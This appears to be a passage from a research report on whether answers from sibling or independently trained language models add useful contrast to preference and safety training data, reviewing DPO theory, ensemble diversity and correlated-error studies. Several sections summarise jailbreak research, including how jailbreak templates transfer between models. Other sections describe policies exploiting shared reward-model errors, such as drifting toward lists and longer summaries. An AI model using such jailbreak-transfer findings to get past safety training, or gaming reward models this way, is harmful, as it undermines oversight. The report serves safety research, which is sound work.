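An independently trained model C that misreads the weight only 5% of the time would raise the contrast to 90.5%. But C may have learned the same error from similar text, which would make it no more useful than B. If q is the probability that another model shares the flaw and misreads the weight 95% of the time, and it otherwise misreads the weight 5% of the time, its expected contrast with the policy is 0.905 − 0.81q. With q = 0.9 for a sibling and q = 0.5 for an independent model, the expected contrasts are 18% and 50%. Ancestry matters here only because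 it changes q, so the advantage of independent models depends on how much lower their q is in practice.

### Failures the policy would never commit

An independent model can also add contrasts that are of little use. Suppose the policy never misbehaves on some prompt and C misbehaves 30% of the time. A mixed pair then gives a visible contrast 30% of the time, but the policy's answer is already the good one in every such pair.

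How much such pairs teach depends on the training method. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where DPO ends up if the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_ref is the starting model and β sets how closely training holds the policy to it. DPO multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor, so it can't lower the probability of an answer that the starting model would never give. The formula treats every answer separately, but in a real network, penalizing one unsafe answer can make similar ones less likely, so the pair may still help. The pair is probably more useful for training a reward model, which may later have to score a policy that has drifted toward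 C's kind of failure.

Even if C and the policy share a type of misbehavior, C's examples may look different. Xun and colleagues tested ways to produce a model's rare answers with less compute, such as adding a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that encourages the behavior. They checked whether the results resembled the rare answers the model gives on its own. No method both saved compute and closely matched those answers. The researchers did not test other checkpoints as substitutes, but a developer who uses a sibling or an outside model to find the policy's failures faces the same problem.

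### What a borrowed answer costs

Sampling from another checkpoint lowers exposure only when its answers replace some of the policy's own and are less likely to show the flaw. Suppose the policy is B, which shows the flaw in 1 in 100 answers, and the developer can sample only four answers. Replacing B's answers one at a time with answers from A, which lacks the flaw, lowers exposure from 3.94% to 2.97%, 1.99%, 1.00% and then zero.

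For pairs, the most useful comparison is one where the policy fails and the other answer is sound. If the policy's rate is a, two policy answers provide this with probability 2a(1 − a), because either of them might be the failure. A policy answer and a sibling's answer provide it with probability a(1 − b). The mixed pair is better only if

$$b < 2a - 1$$

A pair of answers provides a contrast when one misbehaves and the other doesn't. Replacing one of two policy answers with an answer from a sibling that never misbehaves can't make a contrast more likely unless the policy misbehaves more than half the time on that prompt. Comparing the mixed pair with two policy answers is a stricter test than asking which partner is best for a given policy answer, because it counts the second policy answer as another chance to fail. If the policy gives an adult dose once in 500 answers, two of its answers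 provide a contrast about 0.4% of the time. Replacing one with an answer from a sibling that never makes the mistake cuts this to 0.2%.

A developer has to choose a mixture without knowing which kinds of flaw the policy has. In this example, the dataset has 271,000 prompts and the policy has two unrelated flaws. It makes a slip in 1 answer in 500 on every prompt, and it makes a unit error 95% of the time on 1 prompt in 500. The sibling never makes the slip. The table gives the expected number of prompts with a visible contrast.

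| Answers for each prompt | Slip | Unit error |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the policy | 1,082 | 51 |
| One from the policy, one from a sibling with a 20% unit-error rate | 542 | 417 |
| One from the policy, one from a sibling that inherited the unit error | 542 | 51 |
| Two from the policy, one from the sibling with the 20% rate | 1,083 | 443 |

Mixing halves the number of contrasts on the slip, which still leaves hundreds. The developer gets eight times as many contrasts on the unit error if the sibling differs there, but gains nothing otherwise. Adding the sibling's answer as a third avoids the loss on the slip, but the judge then has to compare three answers instead of two. If the judge is cheap to run, as a language model is, adding the sibling's answer looks better than substituting it.

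These counts treat all contrasts as equally useful, but training experiments give reason to doubt this. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained models either on their own answers or on answers from the *UltraFeedback* pool. Llama 3 8B improved its win rate on a general chat benchmark by 9.5 points with its own answers and 3.1 with the pool's. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained 5.6 points with its own answers and 12.7 with the pool's. After a round of training on the pool, Zephyr also gained more from its own answers. Sun and colleagues concluded that variety helps early in preference training and that the policy's own answers help more later. *CroCo* (2026), a method for training models in several languages, also worked much better when the model being trained had written the answers.

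Training a model on other models' answers can make it much less safe than training it on its own. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts and then tried to provoke each into harmful answers. When the models had learned only from their own answers, ranked by a reward model, between 1% and 29% of the attempts succeeded. With answers from a pool of 11 models, the range was 4% to 39%. When a larger model supplied every chosen answer and the model being trained supplied every rejected one, it was 33% to 69%. Training on a model's own answers gave the lowest rate in all six cases, although some of the differences could be due to chance, since each model faced only 100 attempts. The researchers suspect that the models learned to recognize the other model's style instead of what made its answers safe. They did not test sibling checkpoints,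 whose style should be closer to that of the model being trained.

Some evidence suggests that sibling checkpoints can supply useful contrast in general quality. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write and score its own candidates over several rounds of DPO. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. Adding rejected answers from the starting checkpoint and chosen answers from a further-trained one kept the gap wider and raised the model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 19.7% to 29.4%. This result doesn't separate the effect of contrast from the effect of higher-quality chosen answers.

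### Where the assumptions fail

Independence holds only if the prompt and the checkpoint fully determine each answer's chance of misbehaving. Suppose the developer varies the system prompt, and a flaw appears 95% of the time under one version and 5% of the time under another. If the two versions are equally common, the average rate is 50%, and the formula predicts a contrast in half of all pairs. But if both candidates in a pair always get the same system prompt, only 9.5% of pairs show a contrast.

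A developer makes the same mistake by putting an average over many prompts into a formula meant for one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts to solve math problems and to get harmful answers out of models. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as attempts increase. The average success rate over all prompts usually improves much more slowly, because some prompts have extremely low success rates. With an average misbehavior rate of 1%, 100 answers per prompt expose the flaw on 63% of prompts if every prompt has that same rate, but on only 1% if one prompt in 100 always triggers it and the others never do.

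A fallible judge weakens the signal and can reverse it. If the judge picks the sound answer in three quarters of the contrasts, the 77 contrasts in 100 mixed pairs on the dosage prompt yield about 58 correct labels and 19 wrong ones. If it picks the overdose more than half the time, perhaps because that answer sounds more confident, mixed pairs do more harm than pairs from A alone because they give it many more chances to reward the error. False alarms matter most for flaws that are rare across samples. If 1% of answers contain the flaw and the judge flags all of them along with 2% of the sound answers, about two thirds of the flagged answers will be sound.

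The formulas also assume that the dataset contains the prompt that triggers the flaw. If one prompt in a million triggers it, a random collection of 271,000 prompts has a 76% chance of containing none of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how bad the missing prompts might be. They measured the chance of a harmful answer on each of a small set of prompts and found that the highest of these chances rises predictably as the set grows. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk in a set of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

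## Controlled experiments on how much sibling models differ

Mixing checkpoints adds contrast only where the checkpoints fail at different rates on the same prompt. To find out how shared training affects this, researchers train networks that share known elements, such as starting weights or a pretrained base, and compare the results. Training a large model many times is expensive, so most of these experiments use image classifiers or small language models that label sentences. They are good evidence about the effects of shared training but weaker evidence about unsafe replies from a chat assistant.

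Sibling models saved late in the same training run mostly give the same answers. Siblings fine-tuned separately from the same base model also give matching answers on ordinary inputs, but their answers can differ sharply on unusual ones.

### Snapshots of one run

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes. They compared checkpoints from a single run with networks trained from different random starting weights. Their measure, disagreement, is the fraction of test images that two networks label differently:

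$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_n;\theta_1) \neq f(x_n;\theta_2)\big]$$

Here f(x; θ) is the label that a network with weights θ gives to image x, and each term is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Checkpoints from one training run made similar predictions. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more, even though they were about equally accurate.

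A network that makes more mistakes has more chances to differ from another, so raw disagreement makes less accurate networks look more diverse. Fort and colleagues therefore divided disagreement by the error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. Each point on this diversity-accuracy plot represents one network compared with a fixed reference network.

The plot also shows two limits. The upper limit assumes that the two networks' errors are independent. With ten classes and 90% accuracy, two networks would then disagree on about 19% of images, or 1.9 times their error rate. The lower limit comes from randomly changing the reference network's predicted labels. Changing a tenth of them produces 10% disagreement, but only by lowering accuracy from 90% to about 81%.

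Networks trained from new random starting weights fell short of the upper limit, but they combined accuracy and diversity better than variants built around one trained network. Their advantage was larger on harder tasks and with stronger networks.

The researchers then showed the networks photographs of house numbers, which fit none of the ten classes, and measured how far the networks' predicted probabilities spread around their average. The spread was 0.384 for networks trained from different starts and 0.153 for snapshots from one run. So the snapshots did differ on strange inputs, but less than half as much as the independent networks.

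Changing the training schedule can make snapshots differ more. In *Snapshot Ensembles*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2017) changed the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is. The learning rate normally starts high and ends low, so the network settles into one solution. They let the network settle, saved a copy, and then raised the learning rate sharply to move the network away from that solution. They did this five or six times in most runs.

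A single 100-layer network sorting images into 100 classes had an error rate of 19.25%. Averaging snapshots from an ordinary run gave 19.30%, while averaging snapshots from the cyclic run gave 17.41%. With a 40-layer network, the cyclic snapshots did about as well as two independently trained networks but took only as much training as one. The ordinary snapshots added so little because the last three, all saved after the learning rate had dropped, made highly correlated predictions. Earlier ones differed more but were much less accurate.

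Fort and colleagues tested a related cyclic training method and found that networks trained from new random starts were still significantly more diverse. In *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) attributed this to each cycle starting from the previous snapshot's weights. Pooling snapshots can still be worthwhile, since *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) found that it could improve machine translation without extra training time.

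A weak early snapshot can still provide contrast for preference data, though much of that contrast will be in general skill. The snapshots in a real preference pipeline may also differ more than these did. Anthropic's weekly policies each trained against a new reward model, while the snapshots within one of Huang's ordinary runs differed only in how long they had trained. Li and colleagues' results on math problems suggest the same.

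### How early two runs separate

Many siblings fall between these extremes because they share the first part of their training and then separate. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made extremely small changes to otherwise identical runs. A change made early in training reliably led the runs to different solutions, but the effect shrank quickly when the change came later. In one test, they averaged the weights of two networks. The averaged network performs about as well as either original if both reached the same solution, and usually worse if they didn't. Researchers call this rise in error a loss barrier.

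*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in language models. When several runs branched from one partly trained model, their predictions differed less the later they branched, following a simple power law. The paper concludes that snapshots from the end of a run and variants made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) are both much less diverse than models with separate histories. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

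The spread between separately trained models also shrinks as they get larger, though slowly. For Pythia, a family of small open models built for research, the fitted curve implies about 27% less spread for a model ten times the size.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, studied an extreme case of sharing, in which all members of an ensemble use one set of weights and each adds a small learned adjustment. On familiar photographs, the spread between predictions was 0.037 for independent networks and 0.002 for networks that shared weights. On unfamiliar images of house numbers, the spread rose to 0.277 for the independent networks but only 0.010 for the sharing networks, whose predictions stayed nearly identical. LoRA also adds a small adjustment to shared weights, but the ensemble members here were trained together, so they resemble LoRA models only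 loosely.

Separate LoRA fine-tunes can differ noticeably. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated a LoRA fine-tune and changed only the seed, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. They had expected the choice of 1,000 benchmark questions to create an uncertainty of about 3.4 percentage points. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

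At the other end of the scale are models that share no weights at all. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five Pythia runs at each of five sizes, with the same recipe but different pretraining seeds. For a given passage, they measured the gap between two models' next-word probabilities p and q with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the models agree exactly:

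$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The models first became more similar as they learned which words are common, then diverged as they began to use context. The larger models then slowly became more similar again, while the smallest hardly did. By the end, the models agreed closely on frequent words but differed more on rare words than they had before training, when they all gave every word nearly the same probability.

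The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, so current sibling models may well be more alike. *PolyPythias* (2025), which released the runs, found language modeling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is compatible with large differences on rare words, because rare words contribute little to an average.

### Reward models from five pretrainings

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the experiment closest to preference training. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the pretraining seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, changing only the fine-tuning seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging assistant replies using Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons,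 and judging whether a summary was faithful to its source.

On familiar data the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. A policy then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table shows how often two reward models picked different answers. Two random picks would differ 94% of the time.

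| Task | Size of reward model | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 31% | 55% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 35% | 61% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 43% | 60% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 38% | 59% |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 42% | 59% |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 45% | 56% |

Eisenstein and colleagues emphasize the gap between the last two columns, which appears in every row. But the shared-pretraining column shows that changing only the fine-tuning seed produces more than half of the disagreement in each row, and 80% in the largest models that judged assistant replies. If the trend continues with size, models fine-tuned separately from the same pretraining would differ nearly as much as models pretrained separately, though three sizes are too few to rely on.

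Siblings were also more likely than models with different pretraining seeds to share the errors that made bad answers score well. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its picks beat a random summary by an average of 2.2 points on its own scores, 2.0 on its siblings' scores, and 1.7 on the scores of models with a different pretraining seed. Agreement between reward models fell further as a policy trained against one of them, especially when their pretraining seeds differed.

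The researchers then picked answers using the average score from five reward models. They measured how often these answers beat answers from the original policy, according to a larger reward model. For summaries, answers picked by a single 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five siblings and 90.0% for five models with different pretraining seeds. For assistant replies, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. When a separate language model judged the answers, the advantage of different pretraining seeds was significant for summaries but not for assistant replies.

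Every member shared some errors even when the members were pretrained separately. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the averaged scores, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the policy trained for quality. When it trained for faithfulness, it wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which are harder to get wrong. Policies trained against individual members drifted in the same ways. The researchers suspect that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers differ greatly from the training data.

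The experiment measured how these models judged text that another model had written. Two models could disagree as judges and still write equally unsafe answers. The experiment does show that models with equal accuracy on familiar data can differ greatly on new data, and that separate pretraining adds to those differences. Finding out whether either result holds to the same degree for models that write the candidates would require a separate test.

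### One hundred fine-tunes of one base

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained model, Google's BERT, 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

On ordinary test examples, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models chosen at random gave the same label 93.1% of the time. All 100 models labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly and 526 incorrectly. Each model got about 1,600 wrong, so all its siblings shared roughly a third of a typical model's mistakes. Some of these 526 examples were probably mislabeled, while others required counting or world knowledge.

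McCoy and colleagues then tested the sibling models on HANS, a set of examples built to catch models that take shortcuts. A model that relies only on shared words will label "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor." On examples like this, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The best and worst siblings must therefore have disagreed on at least 66% of these examples, so a judge comparing their answers would have had many differences to see.

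Passive sentences gave the opposite result. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply that the senators helped the managers, but no model was right on more than 4% of such examples. Any two siblings could therefore disagree on at most about 8% of them, and both would fail on nearly all the rest. Since all 100 models had the same base model and fine-tuning data, the experiment can't show whether the base model or the data caused the error.

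There is real evidence that siblings differ on edge cases, but it is uneven. Accuracy varied greatly between siblings in only one of the six HANS categories. In the other five, the siblings got either nearly all the examples right or most of them wrong.

A later analysis helps explain why these siblings differed more than late snapshots do. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues looked for loss barriers between the 100 models. They found two groups separated by barriers, essentially the models that used grammar and those that relied on shared words. Separate fine-tunes of one base can evidently reach different solutions, while the last few snapshots of an ordinary run usually share one.

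### Why equal scores can hide different behavior

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the general problem its name. A training process is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these models it returns depends on accidents such as the random seed, because the data and training objective don't determine it.

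They distinguish this from a structural failure, where the training data rewards the flaw. For example, doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, so a classifier trained on their photographs does better if it treats ink as a sign of cancer. Every model trained well on that data should pick up the flaw, whether or not the models are siblings, whereas a flaw caused by underspecification appears in only some models.

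A developer who mixes siblings is relying on failures that vary between them. In the French dosage prompt, the pretraining text might contain too few weights in pounds to settle how a model should interpret them. Two fine-tuned siblings could then interpret them differently by chance. But if the fine-tuning examples treated every weight as kilograms, all the siblings would learn the error.

McCoy and colleagues had guessed that models would vary even more if pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by pretraining a larger BERT five times and fine-tuning each copy 20 times. Accuracy on the ordinary test again stayed within about one percentage point, but it varied much more on HANS and on tests with misspellings, negations or distracting phrases. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected accuracy on these harder tests.

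By a rough estimate from D'Amour and colleagues' figures, the pretraining seed accounts for about 16% of the variance in HANS accuracy and up to 55% on the other tests, and the fine-tuning seed accounts for the rest. They warn that their data probably don't meet the assumptions of the usual significance test, so these percentages are only a guide. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhong and colleagues, who found in 2021 that a new pretraining seed added less disagreement between BERT models than a new fine-tuning seed did.

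The same flaw can also be strong in one sibling and weak in another. D'Amour and colleagues used a sentence-similarity test to measure how closely a model's associations between jobs and gender followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models and had little to do with accuracy. Scores on different edge-case tests were also mostly weakly correlated with each other, so a sibling that handles one kind of edge case well may be a poor choice for another.

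Chance in the choice of test questions can't explain differences of this size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated this kind of chance from real differences between models by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The real variation in accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller size and 2.08 points for the larger, whose fine-tuning is less stable. Both are far smaller than a range of 0% to 66%.

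A developer therefore can't judge a pool of siblings by how similarly they answer everyday prompts, and has to test for the particular behavior. Siblings that agree 93% of the time may disagree on an unusual prompt, as they did when subject and object were swapped, or all fail together, as they did on passives. These experiments probably understate how much real siblings differ, because the researchers changed only the seed, while developers also change data and methods.

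### Seeds and harmful requests

Few researchers have repeated these comparisons with chat models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sibling models by fine-tuning each base model five times on the same data with different seeds, then testing the models with harmful requests. Every fine-tuned model was more harmful than its base. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

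If we read each score as the fraction of requests that a model complied with, the Fréchet bounds imply that a judge would see the two most different siblings both comply with between 55% and 73% of the requests, and exactly one comply with between 9% and 45%. A developer would need the results for each prompt to narrow these ranges.

The title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* suggests that siblings commonly differ in which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) work on them. The paper also cites two results that make siblings look less useful. Larsen (2026) found that random sampling alone changed a model's decision to comply or refuse on about a quarter of prompts, so sampling the policy a second time often provides the contrast without a sibling. Hughes and colleagues (2025) found that the prompts that most easily jailbreak one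 model also tend to be the most effective on others, so siblings' failures are likely to overlap.

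## How independent existing models are, and whether judges share their errors

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that siblings, models given safety training from the same base model, have almost the same weaknesses. The "identically trained" models in the title, which break on different jailbreaks, come from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The researchers started from 75 released billion-parameter base models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 datasets. They put every base model through the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the 150 resulting models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers then measured how closely two models' rates of non-refusal matched from prompt to prompt, after correcting for sampling noise.

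| Relation between the two models | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Second model's rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, as a share of the first model's rate | Chance that a prompt that breaks the first model at least 90% of the time does the same to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| New pretraining run, same data | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
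| New pretraining run, different data | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

On the prompts where one model fails most often, a separately pretrained model fails only about 7% less often, even though the correlations make the two look quite different. If the policy complies with such a prompt 90% of the time, a sibling would refuse about 10.5% of the time and a separately pretrained model about 16%. The separately pretrained model would refuse about 1.5 times as often as the sibling, but in most pairs both models would still fail by complying.

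Separate pretraining makes more difference to which attacks work best. Many of the prompts wrapped a harmful request in one of 91 standard jailbreak templates. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a sibling and 25.3% of the time on a separately pretrained model. Some attacks that work well on the policy should therefore work less well on an independent model, so pairing responses from the two should give a judge a contrast.

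In the BERT experiments, by contrast, the fine-tuning seed often mattered more than the pretraining seed. This may be because BERT's fine-tuning began with a new, random output layer, while here only the order of the examples changed. Siblings that also differ in their data may be less alike. The paper cites Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that branches of one run can refuse differently after the same safety training even if only the last 1% of their pretraining text differs.

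Non-refusal is also an imprecise measure of harm. The automatic judge put the average rate at 53%, and a human audit lowered it to about 28%. In the researchers' own labels for 1,200 answers, siblings still agreed with each other more than separately pretrained models did.

### Harmful answers from seven released models

Models from several developers can give the judge widely differing answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) collected one answer to each of 6,000 prompts, about half of them malicious, from each of seven open models. The models came from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. A language model labeled each answer as harmful or not.

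The seven models gave 1,535 harmful answers, just under 4% of the total, on only 509 prompts. If the models had failed independently at the same rates, the harmful answers would have been spread over about 1,370 prompts. All seven failed together on only 18 prompts. On the other 491, a judge comparing all the answers would have seen both harmful and harmless ones.

On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and every other model answered safely. Any one Llama or Qwen model would have given a safe answer on these prompts, while a fourth Gemma model might well have failed too. The three Gemma models failed together even though they differ in size and come from two generations. Mishra and colleagues attribute such overlap to shared data and methods.

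One answer per model and prompt is too few to tell how much of the contrast comes from using different models. If a model handles a prompt safely half the time, a second sample from that model would often have supplied the safe answer too.

### Shared mistakes on factual questions

Surveys of factual errors cover many more models. They are most relevant to answers that are unsafe because they are wrong, such as an ibuprofen dose that is too high, and less relevant to whether a model helps with harmful requests.

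*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models) and Stanford's HELM (71 models). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on HELM. Random choice among the wrong options would give 12.7% and 33%.

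Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which appears to be an extension of the text-only Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer as that model on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. A developer who picks models from different companies may therefore get less independence than expected.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how different factors affect how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points, sharing an architecture added 7.6, and both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 5.0. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while the same increase in accuracy added 13.5. When both are wrong, two strong models from different companies can therefore agree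 more often than two average models from the same company.

This measure starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both models are wrong. It also treats two different wrong answers as a sign of independence, although for preference data such a pair is still a shared failure.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all questions and corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time. Their measure is

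$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities, and c_exp is the chance expected for independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike. This trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. If the trend has continued since the study, today's much stronger models may share even more mistakes.

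Numerical estimates show how far off an answer is, which multiple-choice answers don't. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers and measured each error in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Errors were not clearly more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families.

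A formula from survey statistics translates such correlations into a number of independent answers. If every pair among N answers has correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1, and thirty from different models about 1.65.

Most of the error came from the question rather than from random variation between samples, so it resembles the misread weight in the French dosage prompt more than an occasional slip. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of a model's answers but changed the error of a ten-answer average by about 1% at most. Mixing answers from five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's answers separately, but no mixture did significantly better than the most accurate model.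 These results are for averages, so they may not apply to a judge, which needs only one better answer.

Leading commercial models also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. This probably overstates what the models have in common, because some events are hard for anyone to predict. For example, two forecasters who always answer 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

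### Why crossing families barely reduced shared errors

Lower correlation doesn't guarantee many fewer shared failures. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims. This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. They compared families using probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The models' text answers had similarly correlated errors.

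The correlations given earlier, 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, came from one kind of probe. With that probe, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the correlation was again lower across families (0.42 within, 0.35 across), but the share that both models accepted was slightly higher (8.4% within, 8.9% across).

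The shared-failure formula explains this, because its two parts, the product of the error rates and the correlation term, each contributed about half. Among the three families with more than one model, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation term from 4.9% to 3.8% with the first kind of probe, while the product of the error rates rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. This small gain disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar size. The share of false claims that both models accepted varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

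A more accurate partner can help as much as a less related one. If two models each err on 20% of claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both err on 9.8% of claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to about 8%, and reducing the partner's error rate to 15% instead has about the same effect.

Correlation matters more when misbehavior is rare, because two independent models would almost never misbehave together. If two models each misbehave 1% of the time, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about 27% of their shared failures. At the 20% error rate, the same change removed only 16%. Pairing models from different families might therefore help more with rare unsafe behavior than it did with false claims, if it lowers the correlation by as much. The partner's safety still matters, since halving its rate of misbehavior at a fixed correlation would remove about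 30% of the shared failures.

### Similar wording and similar ideas

Most prompts in preference data have no fixed list of possible answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. It measured the similarity between answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some models produced identical sentences.

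Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

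They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. About 80% compared time to a river, but there were also dozens of rarer comparisons, including to a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied. This suggests a developer can get some variety from the models it already has.

This kind of similarity is a poor guide to safety. A reply that recommends an overdose of ibuprofen can be identical to a safe reply except for the dose, yet share almost no words with another reply that recommends the same overdose.

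### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A language model used as a judge can share errors with the candidates too. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key, so this judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same one. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate models by marking some of their correct answers wrong.

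Goel and colleagues ran a more realistic test in which nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

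Bias also seems to grow with relatedness. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges that assess models trained on another model's output. The average bias score was 19.3% when that other model was a descendant of the judge, 8.9% when it belonged to the same series as the judge, and 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family.

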